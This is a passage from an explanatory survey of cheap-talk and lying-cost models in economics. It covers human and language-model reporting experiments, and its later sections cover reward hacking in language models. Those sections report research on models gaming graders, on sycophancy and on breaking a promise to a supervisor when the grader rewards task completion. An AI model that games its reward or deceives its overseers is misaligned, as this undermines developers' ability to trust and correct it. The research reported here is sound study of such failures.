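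Instead of asking for a claim, head office could let the manager set the budget. It would then lose b², or 0.0064 in the example. That is less than the 0.026 it loses with cheap talk, or the 0.015 it loses by relying on claims when the lying cost c is 0.05. But when c is 0.5, it loses only 0.0006 by relying on claims. Kartik's numerical results suggest that when c is at least 0.25, relying on claims is better than letting the manager decide, at any level of bias.

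The model also links cheap talk to the case where managers can prove what they need. As c rises, managers exaggerate less and the group claiming the maximum shrinks, so the outcome approaches complete honesty. Kartik shows that letting managers with a large bias stay silent at no cost needn't change this. If head office treats silence as an admission that the project needs nothing, no manager gains by staying silent.

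### Receivers who believe what they hear

A claim can be costly to inflate even when lying carries no penalty, if some receivers take it literally. Suppose a stock analyst wants investors to act as if a share were worth b more than it is. A fraction q of investors believe the forecast, and the rest work out how much the analyst has inflated it. In Kartik and colleagues' equilibrium, the analyst overstates the share's value by b/q.

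If the analyst's bias is 0.08 and a quarter of investors are credulous, the forecast is 0.32 too high. Credulous investors overvalue the share by 0.32, while the others subtract the inflation and value it correctly. The average response is 0.08 too high, which is what the analyst wants. Credulous investors do worse when there are fewer of them, because the analyst inflates the forecast more. If only a tenth of investors were credulous, the forecast would be 0.8 too high and the average response would be the same.

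The analyst gets this ideal result only because they care about the average response. If there is instead a single investor, who is credulous with probability q, inflation is again b/q, but a credulous investor overshoots what the analyst wants and a sophisticated one undershoots it. The risk of overshooting limits exaggeration in the same way as a lying cost. The analyst's expected loss is b²(1/q − 1), which is 0.0192 when q is a quarter and rises as q falls.

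Kartik and colleagues use the model to assess "Chinese walls", rules that separate a bank's research from its investment-banking business. If all investors were sophisticated, a bank would want to reduce its analysts' bias, because the bias would only make their forecasts less informative. A bank that can deceive credulous investors may not want to reduce it. Mandatory separation would protect those investors, and sophisticated ones would lose nothing because they can decode the forecasts anyway.

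These results again assume that forecasts have no upper limit. With a limit, the analyst eventually runs out of higher forecasts and gives the best shares the same one.

### Burning money to gain credibility

Senders can also pay for credibility without telling a costly lie. In *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000), the sender can combine free messages with a wasteful expense that the receiver can observe. Burning a given amount costs every sender the same, whatever θ is, whereas a lie costs more the further it is from the truth.

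Burned money can still reveal θ completely. Suppose needs run from 0 to 1 and head office believes that a manager who burns 2bθ needs θ. With a bias b of 0.08, a manager who needs $500,000 burns 0.08 and one who needs $1 million burns 0.16. A manager who overstates the need by x gains 2bx − x² from the larger budget but burns an extra 2bx, for a net loss of x². Understating it by x also brings a net loss of x², so every manager burns the amount that matches their true need.

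The expense can separate managers with higher needs from those with lower needs, because managers with higher needs gain more from a larger budget. In Spence's model of education, by contrast, workers separate because education costs less for the more productive ones.

If needs are spread evenly, managers burn 0.08 on average for this credibility, which brings their expected loss to 0.086. That is slightly less than the 0.090 they would lose with no communication, but far more than the 0.033 they lose with three cheap-talk intervals. Karamychev and Visser (2016), in *Optimal signaling with cheap talk and money burning*, find that in the equilibria that are best for the sender, burned money never reveals every value of θ. With quadratic losses and a broad class of distributions, the sender burns money only to adjust the boundaries between intervals, if at all.

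The two kinds of cost become similar when lying costs very little. As c shrinks, claims become so large that their cost hardly depends on the truth. If θ has a lower bound and claims have no upper bound, each sender's cost of lying then approaches 2bθ, the same as the amount burned.

Lying costs rule out more of the less informative outcomes than the option to burn money does, because senders with a higher θ have their own reason to make higher claims. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, points out that every cheap-talk equilibrium survives when burning is possible, because all senders can burn nothing. This remains true even if the receiver must never infer a lower θ from a larger expense.

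Full revelation also requires the sender to have enough money to burn, which in the example means a budget of 0.16. *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2006) proves that as the budget shrinks to zero, every equilibrium approaches one from the cheap-talk game. With a tiny budget, a sender would burn all of it to pass for someone with a noticeably higher θ, so burning money no longer separates the two. The note also corrects an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem, though their full-revelation result stands. It shows that the option to burn money can't make free messages informative where they would otherwise convey nothing, except in coincidental cases.

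Commitment can make burning money more useful. Liu and Yu (2024) study a mediator who can require the sender to burn an amount that depends on the sender's report. They find that when the sender's preferences don't depend on the facts and the budget for burning is large enough, increasing it further raises the sender's payoff, except where the outcome reduces to cheap talk.

A cost that is unrelated to lying can also suppress communication. Munif, Varma and Lasaulce (2026), in *Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch*, consider a sender who commits to a way of encoding information and bears a cost that depends on the size of the signal, not on whether it is misleading. When the channel is noisy and the cost exceeds a threshold, the sender conveys nothing.

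### Reports tied to a private standard

In the lying-cost model, the receiver knows that the truth is the least costly message for each θ. In practice, auditors may compare a report with an internal estimate that the receiver never sees. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, calls this estimate an *anchor*. A stock analyst's anchor might be the output of a valuation model, and an auditor's might be the score from an internal checklist. The sender incurs a cost for moving the report away from the anchor, even when that brings it closer to the truth.

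Suppose θ and the anchor's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The sender's bias is 0.08, and moving the report a distance x from the anchor carries a penalty of cx². These figures follow from Bertomeu's formulas, with losses on the same scale as before.

| Reporting cost c | Share of the anchor's error in the report | Unexplained share | Sender's expected loss |
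|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.00002 | 1.28 |

When c is high, senders report something close to the anchor, including its error. When c is low, they can ignore the anchor with little penalty and report whatever brings the action closest to their own ideal. That ideal rises one for one with θ, so the reports do too, and the receiver can subtract the average inflation and learn θ almost exactly. An institution therefore gets less informative reports when it enforces its internal standard more strictly.

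Up to a point, the sender also benefits from a lower cost, because the receiver makes fewer mistakes. But when c is 0.005, inflation is so wasteful that the sender would do better to convey nothing and lose about 1.01. If the bias is large enough, the sender prefers strict enforcement even at higher levels of c, while the receiver still prefers lax enforcement.

Bertomeu extends the result to other preferences when θ is bounded and reports are unbounded. The extension requires that senders with a higher θ gain more from a higher action, and that the typical anchor rise with θ. As c shrinks, senders spread their reports over a wider range, so the anchor's error becomes small by comparison. The sender's expected cost stays finite. For needs uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, it approaches b, the same average as with burned money. If θ has no lower bound and the conflict persists at very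 low values of θ, the cost grows without limit.

This extension assumes that, in equilibrium, the receiver's responses to the claims senders would make without anchor noise approach the fully informed responses as c approaches zero. This is a strong assumption, close to assuming that the receiver eventually interprets reports correctly. The normal example doesn't need this assumption, because its equilibrium follows directly from the formulas. In both cases, setting c to exactly zero removes the anchor's influence and returns the model to cheap talk.

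### Learning from an anchor that contains no information

Even an anchor that is unrelated to θ can help senders communicate. Suppose each manager starts from a randomly chosen number and pays to move away from it. If head office responds to reports, managers with higher needs gain more from a high report, so they push their numbers up further. Head office learns about θ from these distortions.

In the normal example, an equilibrium with a straight-line response can convey information only if c times the variance of the anchor exactly equals the variance of θ. When this condition holds, there is a family of such equilibria, and head office learns more in those where it responds more strongly to reports. The designer of the reporting system could meet the condition by choosing the variance of the random numbers used as anchors, but would also need to get everyone to play an informative equilibrium.

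Suppose θ and the anchor each have variance 1, c = 1 and the bias is 0.25. In the equilibrium with the highest combined payoff, the unexplained share is 0.25. Compared with no communication, the receiver's loss falls from 1 to 0.25, while the sender's rises from 1.06 to 1.25. The sender gains from a more accurate decision but loses more by moving the report, and so would choose to convey nothing if possible.

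### When free labels work better than numbers

Many organisations pair a number with a verbal judgement, as when an analyst gives a price target and a "buy" or "hold" recommendation. Bertomeu treats the label as cheap talk and the number as a report tied to a private anchor. The sender chooses the label after learning θ but before seeing the anchor. The receiver learns from the label which interval θ is in, and gets some further information from the number about where in that interval it lies.

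For any fixed reporting cost, if the bias is small enough, the sender and receiver both do best with labels alone and worst with numbers alone. With numbers alone, the anchor's error remains even when the two want the same thing. In the normal example with c = 1, about 28 per cent of the variance in θ stays unexplained at any level of bias. Cheap talk loses almost nothing when the bias is very small, because the sender can use many narrow intervals.

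Adding numbers to the labels makes both sides slightly worse off in this case. The intervals are already so narrow that a noisy number adds little information, but it makes the higher of two neighbouring labels more attractive to a sender near the boundary. The intervals then have to be wider for senders to report honestly, which loses more information than the numbers add. Bertomeu proves this for symmetric losses and a bounded θ. In a numerical example, the extra loss is only about a hundredth of the loss with labels alone.

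The ranking can reverse when the bias is larger. In another of Bertomeu's examples, θ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the bias is 0.5 and the sender chooses between two labels. Each label covers a wide range, so the receiver can learn much more from a number about where θ lies within it. The sender and the receiver both prefer combining a label with a number to using either alone.

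## How people and language models report when they gain from exaggerating

Even a small lying cost can turn the vague messages of cheap talk into exaggerated but informative claims. Economists can't observe this cost directly, but they can run experiments with no penalty for lying and check whether people communicate as the cheap-talk model predicts.

### People reveal more than cheap talk allows

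In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003; journal version 2006) ran a version of the Crawford–Sobel game with students in Los Angeles. The sender learns a number, which is equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and sends the receiver one of these numbers as a message. The receiver then chooses a whole number from 1 to 9, and each player earns more points the closer this choice is to their own ideal. No two students were paired more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

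The table compares correlations in the experiment with those in the most informative equilibrium.

| Bias | Truth and message, predicted | Truth and message, observed | Truth and action, predicted | Truth and action, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 |

Messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. But even with a bias of 4, where babbling is the only equilibrium, the messages carried some information about the truth. Cai and Wang call this *overcommunication*.

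The evidence is weaker at the two middle biases. The predicted message correlations assume that a sender who wants to hide whether the truth is 1 or 3 picks one of those numbers at random. If senders instead always sent the same number for each group of true values, the same equilibria would give correlations of 0.87 and 0.71, almost as high as the observed ones. At these biases, receivers' actions also followed the truth slightly less closely than predicted.

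With a bias of 4, senders chose the message 9 in 332 of 580 rounds. The true number averaged 6.0 after a 9 and 2.9 after a 1, so a receiver who knew these averages could have profited from the messages. Most receivers didn't correct enough for exaggeration. After a message of 5, for example, the true number averaged 3.3 but receivers chose 4.3 on average. Receivers earned 65.8 points per round, less than the 71.6 they could have expected from ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders averaged 36.9 points, compared with the 29.5 expected in the babbling equilibrium.

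### Mistaken beliefs about the receiver

Overcommunication can have causes other than a dislike of lying. Cai and Wang looked for simple rules in the choices of 32 students who played 31 rounds with a bias of 4. The last column shows what each rule would have earned against the receivers' actual behaviour.

| Sender's rule | Students | Points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Report the truth | 2 | 22.8 |
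| Add 4 to the truth, up to a maximum of 9 | 8 | 46.1 |
| Always report 9 | 10 | 48.7 |
| Report 7 if the truth is 1, and 9 otherwise | 4 | 50.3 |
| No clear rule | 8 | |

Adding 4 is the best strategy against a receiver who believes every message. It also reveals information, because a sender who says 5 must have seen a 1. These eight students may have felt no reluctance to lie and overestimated how trusting receivers were. The two truthful students might have disliked lying, or might not have thought about the receiver's response.

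Cai and Wang also simulated a population with these rules, in which the unclassified students told the truth half the time and chose at random otherwise. The simulated correlations came close to the observed ones. This only modestly supports the explanation, because they chose the rule for unclassified students partly as an illustration.

Playing more rounds didn't reduce overcommunication. The correlation between truth and message was 0.24 in the first five rounds and 0.34 in the last six. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found similar behaviour among Taiwanese participants. But in an earlier experiment that Cai and Wang discuss, students played 60 rounds and saw a summary of how other pairs had played. Senders gradually revealed less, and receivers became less gullible. Competition between senders can have a similar effect. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*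 (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private preferences reported to the same receiver, and exaggeration increased over time.

### Lying when there is no receiver to persuade

A simpler experiment separates a dislike of lying from mistakes about the receiver. Participants roll a die in private and report the result, and the experimenter pays them more for higher numbers. Nobody else can tell whether a particular report is false, so participants who cared only about money would all report a 6.

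Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 studies in which people could gain by lying. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained. If a die roll paid a dollar per pip, the average report would be about 4.1, compared with 3.5 if everyone were honest.

A quadratic lying cost can explain why people don't all report a 6, but it doesn't fit well if everyone has the same cost. Suppose that overstating the roll by x pips feels as bad as losing 0.25x² dollars. Everyone would then add 2 to their roll where possible, because a third pip would earn another dollar but add $1.25 to the lying cost, so nobody would report a 1 or a 2. If overstating by one pip felt worse than losing a dollar, nobody would lie. Real groups include people who report a 1 and people who falsely report a 6, so the cost would have to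 vary a great deal between people.

Even a lying cost that varies leaves out part of why people report honestly. Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments to distinguish between many possible explanations, and concluded that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest. How honest a report looks depends on what others infer from it. For example, a 6 may look more suspicious than a 5 because it is the most profitable lie. The cost c(m − θ)² in Kartik's model depends only on the message and the truth, so it doesn't account for the desire to be seen as honest.

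The die experiments therefore support the assumption that lying is costly to many people, but not that the cost is quadratic. They also suggest that receivers would have trouble subtracting the exaggeration, because receivers can't see how much a given sender minds lying.

### Language models add their bias to the truth

In June 2026, Hasani Balyani and colleagues published a benchmark in which language models act as the sender. The prompt gives the model the true value θ, the bias b and the payoff formulas, and asks for one short message. The researchers tested eight models with biases from 0 to 0.12 and collected 39,569 messages. Four, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The other four, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, served as the non-reasoning group.

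A statistical decoder, rather than a person or model, served as the receiver. It estimated the average θ behind each kind of message and used that estimate as the action. The table shows the share of uncertainty about θ that the decoded messages removed, with θ sorted into 20 equal bins. A value of 1 means full revelation and 0 means babbling.

| Bias b | Most informative equilibrium | Language models | Ratio |
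|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.5 |

These averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of its answers.

The ratios look large partly because this measure gives a lot of weight to fine detail. At a bias of 0.01, the equilibrium messages already explain 96 per cent of the variance of θ, so full revelation would explain only slightly more. At 0.12 they explain 58 per cent, and full revelation would explain 1.7 times as much. The models still revealed far more than the equilibrium allows at the higher biases, but a ratio of 4.5 doesn't mean that a receiver's decisions would be 4.5 times as good.

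The models typically reported the true value plus the bias, θ + b. With a true value of 0.30 and a bias of 0.12, for instance, the usual message would be 0.42. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of this rule. That figure pools results from a neutral prompt, one that told the model to maximise its payoff and one that stressed honesty, so the models must have added the bias even under the honesty prompt. Adding a constant loses no information, so the decline in information at higher biases must come from messages that departed from the rule.

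The models gained nothing by exaggerating, because the decoder learned to subtract the exaggeration. Even so, their median loss at a bias of 0.12 was 0.0163, about a third of the average loss of 0.0496 that the equilibrium's vague messages would produce.

### Separating ability from inclination

The models might have been precise because they couldn't work out the vague equilibrium messages. To check this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. They then counted how often a model named the equilibrium interval that contained θ. At a bias of 0.12, the equilibrium intervals run from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1.

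A second hint overstated the number of intervals by two, and no equilibrium can have that many. A model that simply follows instructions would try to use that number, while one that works out the equilibrium might notice the mistake.

| Model | Correct interval after correct hint | Correct interval after impossible hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
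| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| Four non-reasoning models | 0% | 0% |

The ranges cover the four positive biases. All the reasoning models could produce the equilibrium intervals with help, but none adopted the equilibrium without it. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes rejected the impossible number and gave the correct intervals anyway. GPT-5.5 may have worked out the equilibrium or just applied a formula to whatever number it received. The formula is standard and probably appears in the models' training data.

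Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models were able to be strategically vague but not inclined to be. However, the experiment gave the models no reason to be vague, since the hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. How the same models would behave when vagueness benefits the sender remains an open question.

The original analysis nearly missed the difference between the models. Its decoder took the first number in each message and fitted one straight line from those numbers to θ. This worked when every message was a plain estimate of θ. But after a hint, one message might be "Interval 7" and another a range from 0.51 to 0.74, and the decoder treated 7 and 0.51 as points on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave the exact boundaries of the seven-interval equilibrium in 80 per cent of its messages, but the analysis counted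 only two intervals.

The researchers corrected this by decoding a range as its midpoint and a label as a category. This raised the estimated information in GPT-5.5's messages from 0.17 to 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53. They also compared the stated intervals with the correct ones without using a fitted decoder. The percentages in the table come from that comparison, so they don't depend on the correction.

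### Why the offset is not evidence of a lying cost

The language models' constant offset resembles the inflation of b/c in the lying-cost model, and matches it exactly if the lying cost c is 1. But the benchmark's payoffs don't penalise false messages, and there is no obvious reason for several different language models to all have a c of 1.

The offset has simpler explanations. A sender who expects the receiver to believe every message should report θ + b, as eight of Cai and Wang's students did when they added 4. A model could also produce θ + b by naming the sender's preferred action, without considering how the receiver will interpret the message. One version of the prompt states that the sender wants an action close to θ + b.

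Changing the stakes could help distinguish these explanations. If the payoffs from the receiver's action were ten times as large and the cost of lying stayed the same, the lying-cost model would predict ten times as much inflation. A sender who expects the receiver to believe the message, or who just names the desired action, would still add b. The benchmark didn't vary the stakes in this way.

The logged messages could provide another test for a lying cost. If claims have no upper limit, the lying-cost model with b = 0.12 and c = 1 predicts inflation of only about 0.06 when θ is 0.02, near the lower bound of θ. Inflation of the full 0.12 at such low values would be evidence against a lying cost.

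### Senders that learn from rewards

The language models received no feedback during the benchmark, whereas the sender in *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) learns from its payoffs by *Q-learning*, a basic form of reinforcement learning. For each value of θ, the algorithm keeps a running estimate of each message's payoff. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate but occasionally tries one at random. The receiver knows how the sender currently chooses messages, including the random choices, and responds with the best estimate of θ.

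When the sender and receiver want the same action, this process can give meaning to messages that started with none. Suppose the sender happens to use one message slightly more often when θ is high. The receiver then responds to it with a slightly higher action, which makes the message more rewarding when θ is high and less rewarding when θ is low. The sender learns to use it more selectively, and its meaning becomes clearer.

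Calvano and colleagues prove that, with little experimentation, any language the sender settles on must be highly informative. In their simulations with 21 possible values of θ, the unexplained share was never above 0.02, but no run reached full revelation. Because messages are sometimes random, the receiver responds cautiously, and the sender learns to compensate by exaggerating how extreme θ is, so the most extreme values end up sharing messages.

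With a bias of more than half the distance between neighbouring values of θ, the sender never settles on any equilibrium. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, its messages kept changing in a cycle:

1. Senders with low or moderate θ learn to use the messages that currently stand for slightly higher values.
2. The receiver lowers the interpretation of those messages, so senders move up again.
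3. The lowest message falls out of use except in random experiments, so it comes to suggest an average θ.
4. Senders with θ near the middle adopt that message, and the process continues.

High values of θ share one or more stable messages throughout. For lower values, the messages almost fully reveal θ, even as their meanings change. Both the sender and the receiver earn more on average than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium. The sender has no lying cost here either, so unusually informative messages are not by themselves evidence of a lying cost.

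The designer of such an algorithm also faces a trade-off in how long to let it experiment. Reducing the randomness very slowly nearly always leads to full revelation when preferences agree, but when they differ, a slower reduction eventually lowers the sender's payoff.

These results depend on the receiver keeping up with the changing language. Calvano and colleagues show that learning faster than the sender is enough, but they suspect that a slower receiver would get less information and that communication might even collapse into babbling. Human receivers may well be too slow, since those in Cai and Wang's experiment still didn't fully correct for exaggeration after 31 rounds with an unchanging bias.

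## Language models optimised against a score

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a set of automatic tests or another model that imitates human ratings. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its score without doing what the developer intended. Here the developer is the designer and the model is the agent, although the model doesn't have to want a high score for training to reinforce behaviour that gets one.

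Rising costs in effort and fees limit how far borrowers game a score, but it is less obvious what a language model pays.

### Qualities that the score leaves out

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use a fixed budget of effort instead of a rising cost. They adapt a 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which employees neglect the parts of a job that are hard to measure. In their model, an answer has several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The language model divides a limited amount of effort, such as computation, among these qualities, and each additional unit of effort spent on a quality improves it less.

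Wang and Huang assume that the model pursues each quality with this strength:

effective weight = λ × reward weight + (1 − λ) × value to the designer

Here λ is the *alignment gap*, which would be 0 for a model that had fully adopted the designer's goals and 1 for a model that responded only to the reward. A quality that the evaluation doesn't cover has a reward weight of zero. Wang and Huang prove that if λ is between 0 and 1, the model puts less effort into every uncovered quality than the designer would like, unless it would neglect that quality anyway. The reward gives the model an added incentive to work on each covered quality, and the extra effort leaves less for the uncovered ones.

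The *distortion index*, used to predict which qualities will suffer, is each quality's effective weight divided by its value to the designer. Suppose the designer values three qualities equally, λ is 0.5, each quality grows with the square root of effort, and there are 3 units of effort.

| Quality | Reward weight | Distortion index | Best effort | Actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.20 |
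| Accuracy | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Ease of maintenance | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 |

The designer loses about 11 per cent of the value that the best division of effort would produce. Wang and Huang attribute sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to a reward that gives too much weight to satisfaction. It does so because human raters can't always tell a pleasant answer from a correct one.

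The index ranks the three qualities correctly here, but Wang and Huang's further claim that a covered quality with an index above 1 gets too much effort is wrong in this example. Accuracy has an index of 1.1 and gets a third less effort than it should, because effort shifts to satisfaction. With quadratic gaming costs, however, a higher weight on one feature doesn't change how far agents distort another. The harm also differs from that of gaming, since users really are more satisfied and the designer loses because everything else is neglected.

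Wang and Huang's proof that the distortion is inevitable depends on some qualities having no effect on the reward. That is plausible for most complicated tasks, but it doesn't follow from the reason they give, which is that any evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does. A single number can reflect every quality. For example, a reward equal to the designer's own valuation would have one dimension and cause no distortion.

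### Agents with more tools

A second result concerns models that use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. Each tool, and each pair of tools that interact, adds at least one quality to check. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer who pays for five checks per tool covers 91 per cent of the qualities with 10 tools, but only 10 per cent with 100. As the number of tools grows, coverage approaches zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of that number.

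Wang and Huang's proof doesn't establish their conclusion that reward hacking becomes more and more severe. Under their formula, a model that faced no evaluation would divide its effort exactly as the designer wanted, because only the designer's values would remain. The loss therefore can't always rise as coverage falls. They suggest giving the same model more tools and measuring the unevaluated qualities, which would test the claim directly.

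Wang and Huang make two further conjectures. The first is that, above some level of capability, a model might gain by making its work harder to evaluate, as well as by shifting effort between qualities. The second is that a more capable model could then leave the designer worse off over some range of capability. They have only a partial argument for the threshold. It assumes that evaluation gets no better as models become more capable, and they haven't shown in general that the net benefit of undermining the evaluation keeps rising with capability.

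### A training penalty that acts like a quadratic cost

During training, developers often penalise a model for moving away from the model they started with, in proportion to the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This penalty rises in the same way as the cost of gaming, but the comparison is only an analogy, worked out here for one feature under simple assumptions.

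Suppose the lengths of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and training shifts the whole distribution by d. At length x, the logarithm of the new probability density divided by the old one is:

(2d(x − μ) − d²)/(2σ²)

The KL divergence is the average of this expression over the new answers. Their average length is μ + d, so x − μ averages d, which gives:

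KL divergence = d²/(2σ²)

If the reward rises by β for each extra word and the penalty has strength τ, training maximises βd − τd²/(2σ²). The best shift is:

d = βσ²/τ

This is d = βγ with gaming ability γ = σ²/τ. The result would be the same if training could change the distribution in other ways, because the best response multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(reward/τ). With a linear reward, this only shifts a normal distribution by d.

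For example, suppose answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, the reward rises by 0.001 per word and τ is 0.1. Training makes answers 100 words longer, which adds 0.1 to the reward and incurs a penalty of 0.05. If the standard deviation were 10 words, training would lengthen them by only one word. Features that vary widely in the starting model are therefore the easiest to move, and a developer can make all features harder to move by raising τ.

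The analogy is imperfect. The penalty is a term in the training objective, so incurring it wastes no effort or money. It applies only during training and doesn't restrain a finished model that finds a way round a test. The shift can also change true quality, unlike distortion in the scoring model. If the starting model's longer answers contain more mistakes, the trained model will make more mistakes.

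A developer who knows β, σ and τ can calculate the shift and allow for it. Someone comparing models from several companies usually doesn't know these values, so they are closer to the lender who can't see how good each borrower is at gaming.

### Scores that charge for exaggeration

A designer can also build a penalty for gaming into the score. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, consider an AI agent that reports the probability that a proposed action will succeed. The designer uses the report to decide whether to approve the action, and the agent benefits from approval. The designer also scores the report for accuracy, using a rule that gives honest reports the best expected score.

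One such rule, the Brier score, penalises the squared difference between the report and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that reports r when the true probability is p lowers its expected score by (r − p)². This loss equals the lying cost in Kartik's model when c is 1.

Suppose the designer wants to approve actions with at least a 0.6 chance of success, and approval is worth 0.04 to the agent on the same scale as the score. The agent will exaggerate by up to 0.2 to get approval, because the penalty for exaggerating by 0.2 is 0.2², or 0.04. The designer should therefore approve reports of 0.8 or more. Many reports will be inflated, but the designer will make the same decisions as with honest reports, just as with a raised pass mark.

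Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a cut-off exists for every scoring rule of this kind, as long as approval isn't worth too much. In the example, the limit on approval's value is 0.16, since no report can exceed 1. The chance of approval can also rise gradually, from 0 at a report of 0.7 to 1 at 0.8, but any gentler slope leads to mistakes. To choose the cut-off, the designer has to know how much the agent values approval compared with accuracy. Lovén and Tarkoma take that ratio as given, but a developer would have to measure it for a real model.

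### Errors with heavy tails

Optimising a score can fail even when nobody games it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a designer who selects the candidates with the highest scores, where each score is a candidate's true value plus an error. This is closer to regressional than to adversarial Goodhart's law, because the candidates don't respond to the score.

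The result depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose half the candidates have a true value of 1 and half have a true value of 0. A candidate worth 0 needs an error 1 unit larger than a candidate worth 1 to reach the same score. The table shows how many times more likely a given score is to come from a candidate worth 1 than from a candidate worth 0. It covers normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, exponential errors with a mean of 1, and power-law errors whose density falls as x^(−3.5).

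| Score | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 90 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 11 | 36,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

If the errors in a score are normally distributed, a higher score is stronger evidence of quality. But when the errors follow a power law, an error of 11 is almost as common as an error of 10, so a very high score mostly indicates a large error.

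El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors in the score are exponentially distributed, stricter selection eventually stops improving the true value of the selected candidates. When the errors instead follow a power law, stricter selection first raises the true value, then lowers it to the average of all candidates. If the worst candidates also have the heaviest-tailed errors, the average true value of those selected can fall without limit.

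A simulation of 100,000 recommendation algorithms illustrates the danger of selecting for a measured score. The measured score underestimates how addicted users become to what they have already seen, but it still has a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The best algorithm achieves 56,539 on the true goal, while the one with the highest measured score achieves only 986.

A KL penalty doesn't solve this problem. Suppose errors follow the same power law, starting at 1, so the starting model produces an output with an error above about 4,000 once in a billion attempts. If training raises the frequency of such outputs to 1 per cent, the KL divergence is only 0.15, but the average score rises by about 66. None of that rise is a real improvement if errors are independent of quality. If the score were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence would allow a rise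 of only 0.55. The quadratic cost therefore limits how far a score can rise only if extreme errors are rare enough.

### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do what they believe the grader will reward when the developer or users want something else. Telling a model in a prompt what the grader rewards might reveal that it was being tested, so the researchers changed its beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents.

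They trained two copies of each model. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users who preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The choice of quotation mark does not affect how the code runs. If each copy tends to use the marks its own grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

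Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made 36 copies of each version, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on average, while the balance between the other three changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

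In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing the task | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents praising task completion did not make the late version less honest, since it had broken its promise about as often before seeing any documents. The main change was that it became far more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

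Training models on tasks whose scores they can game seems to strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), researchers trained a large model on many tasks vulnerable to reward hacking, and the effects spread beyond cheating in training.

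The o3 results come from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and the method assumes that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. In models that the researchers had trained to please a known authority, the method usually identified that authority, though it often failed for the model trained to please users.

These experiments come closest to measuring Wang and Huang's alignment gap. In the scoring model's terms, they reverse the sign of the weight and measure the response, which depends on both the stakes and gaming ability. Both kinds of quotation mark are equally easy to write, so the growing response to style preferences probably reflects a stronger drive to satisfy the grader rather than a lower cost of distortion. The promise test can't distinguish between these explanations.

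### How often models cheat

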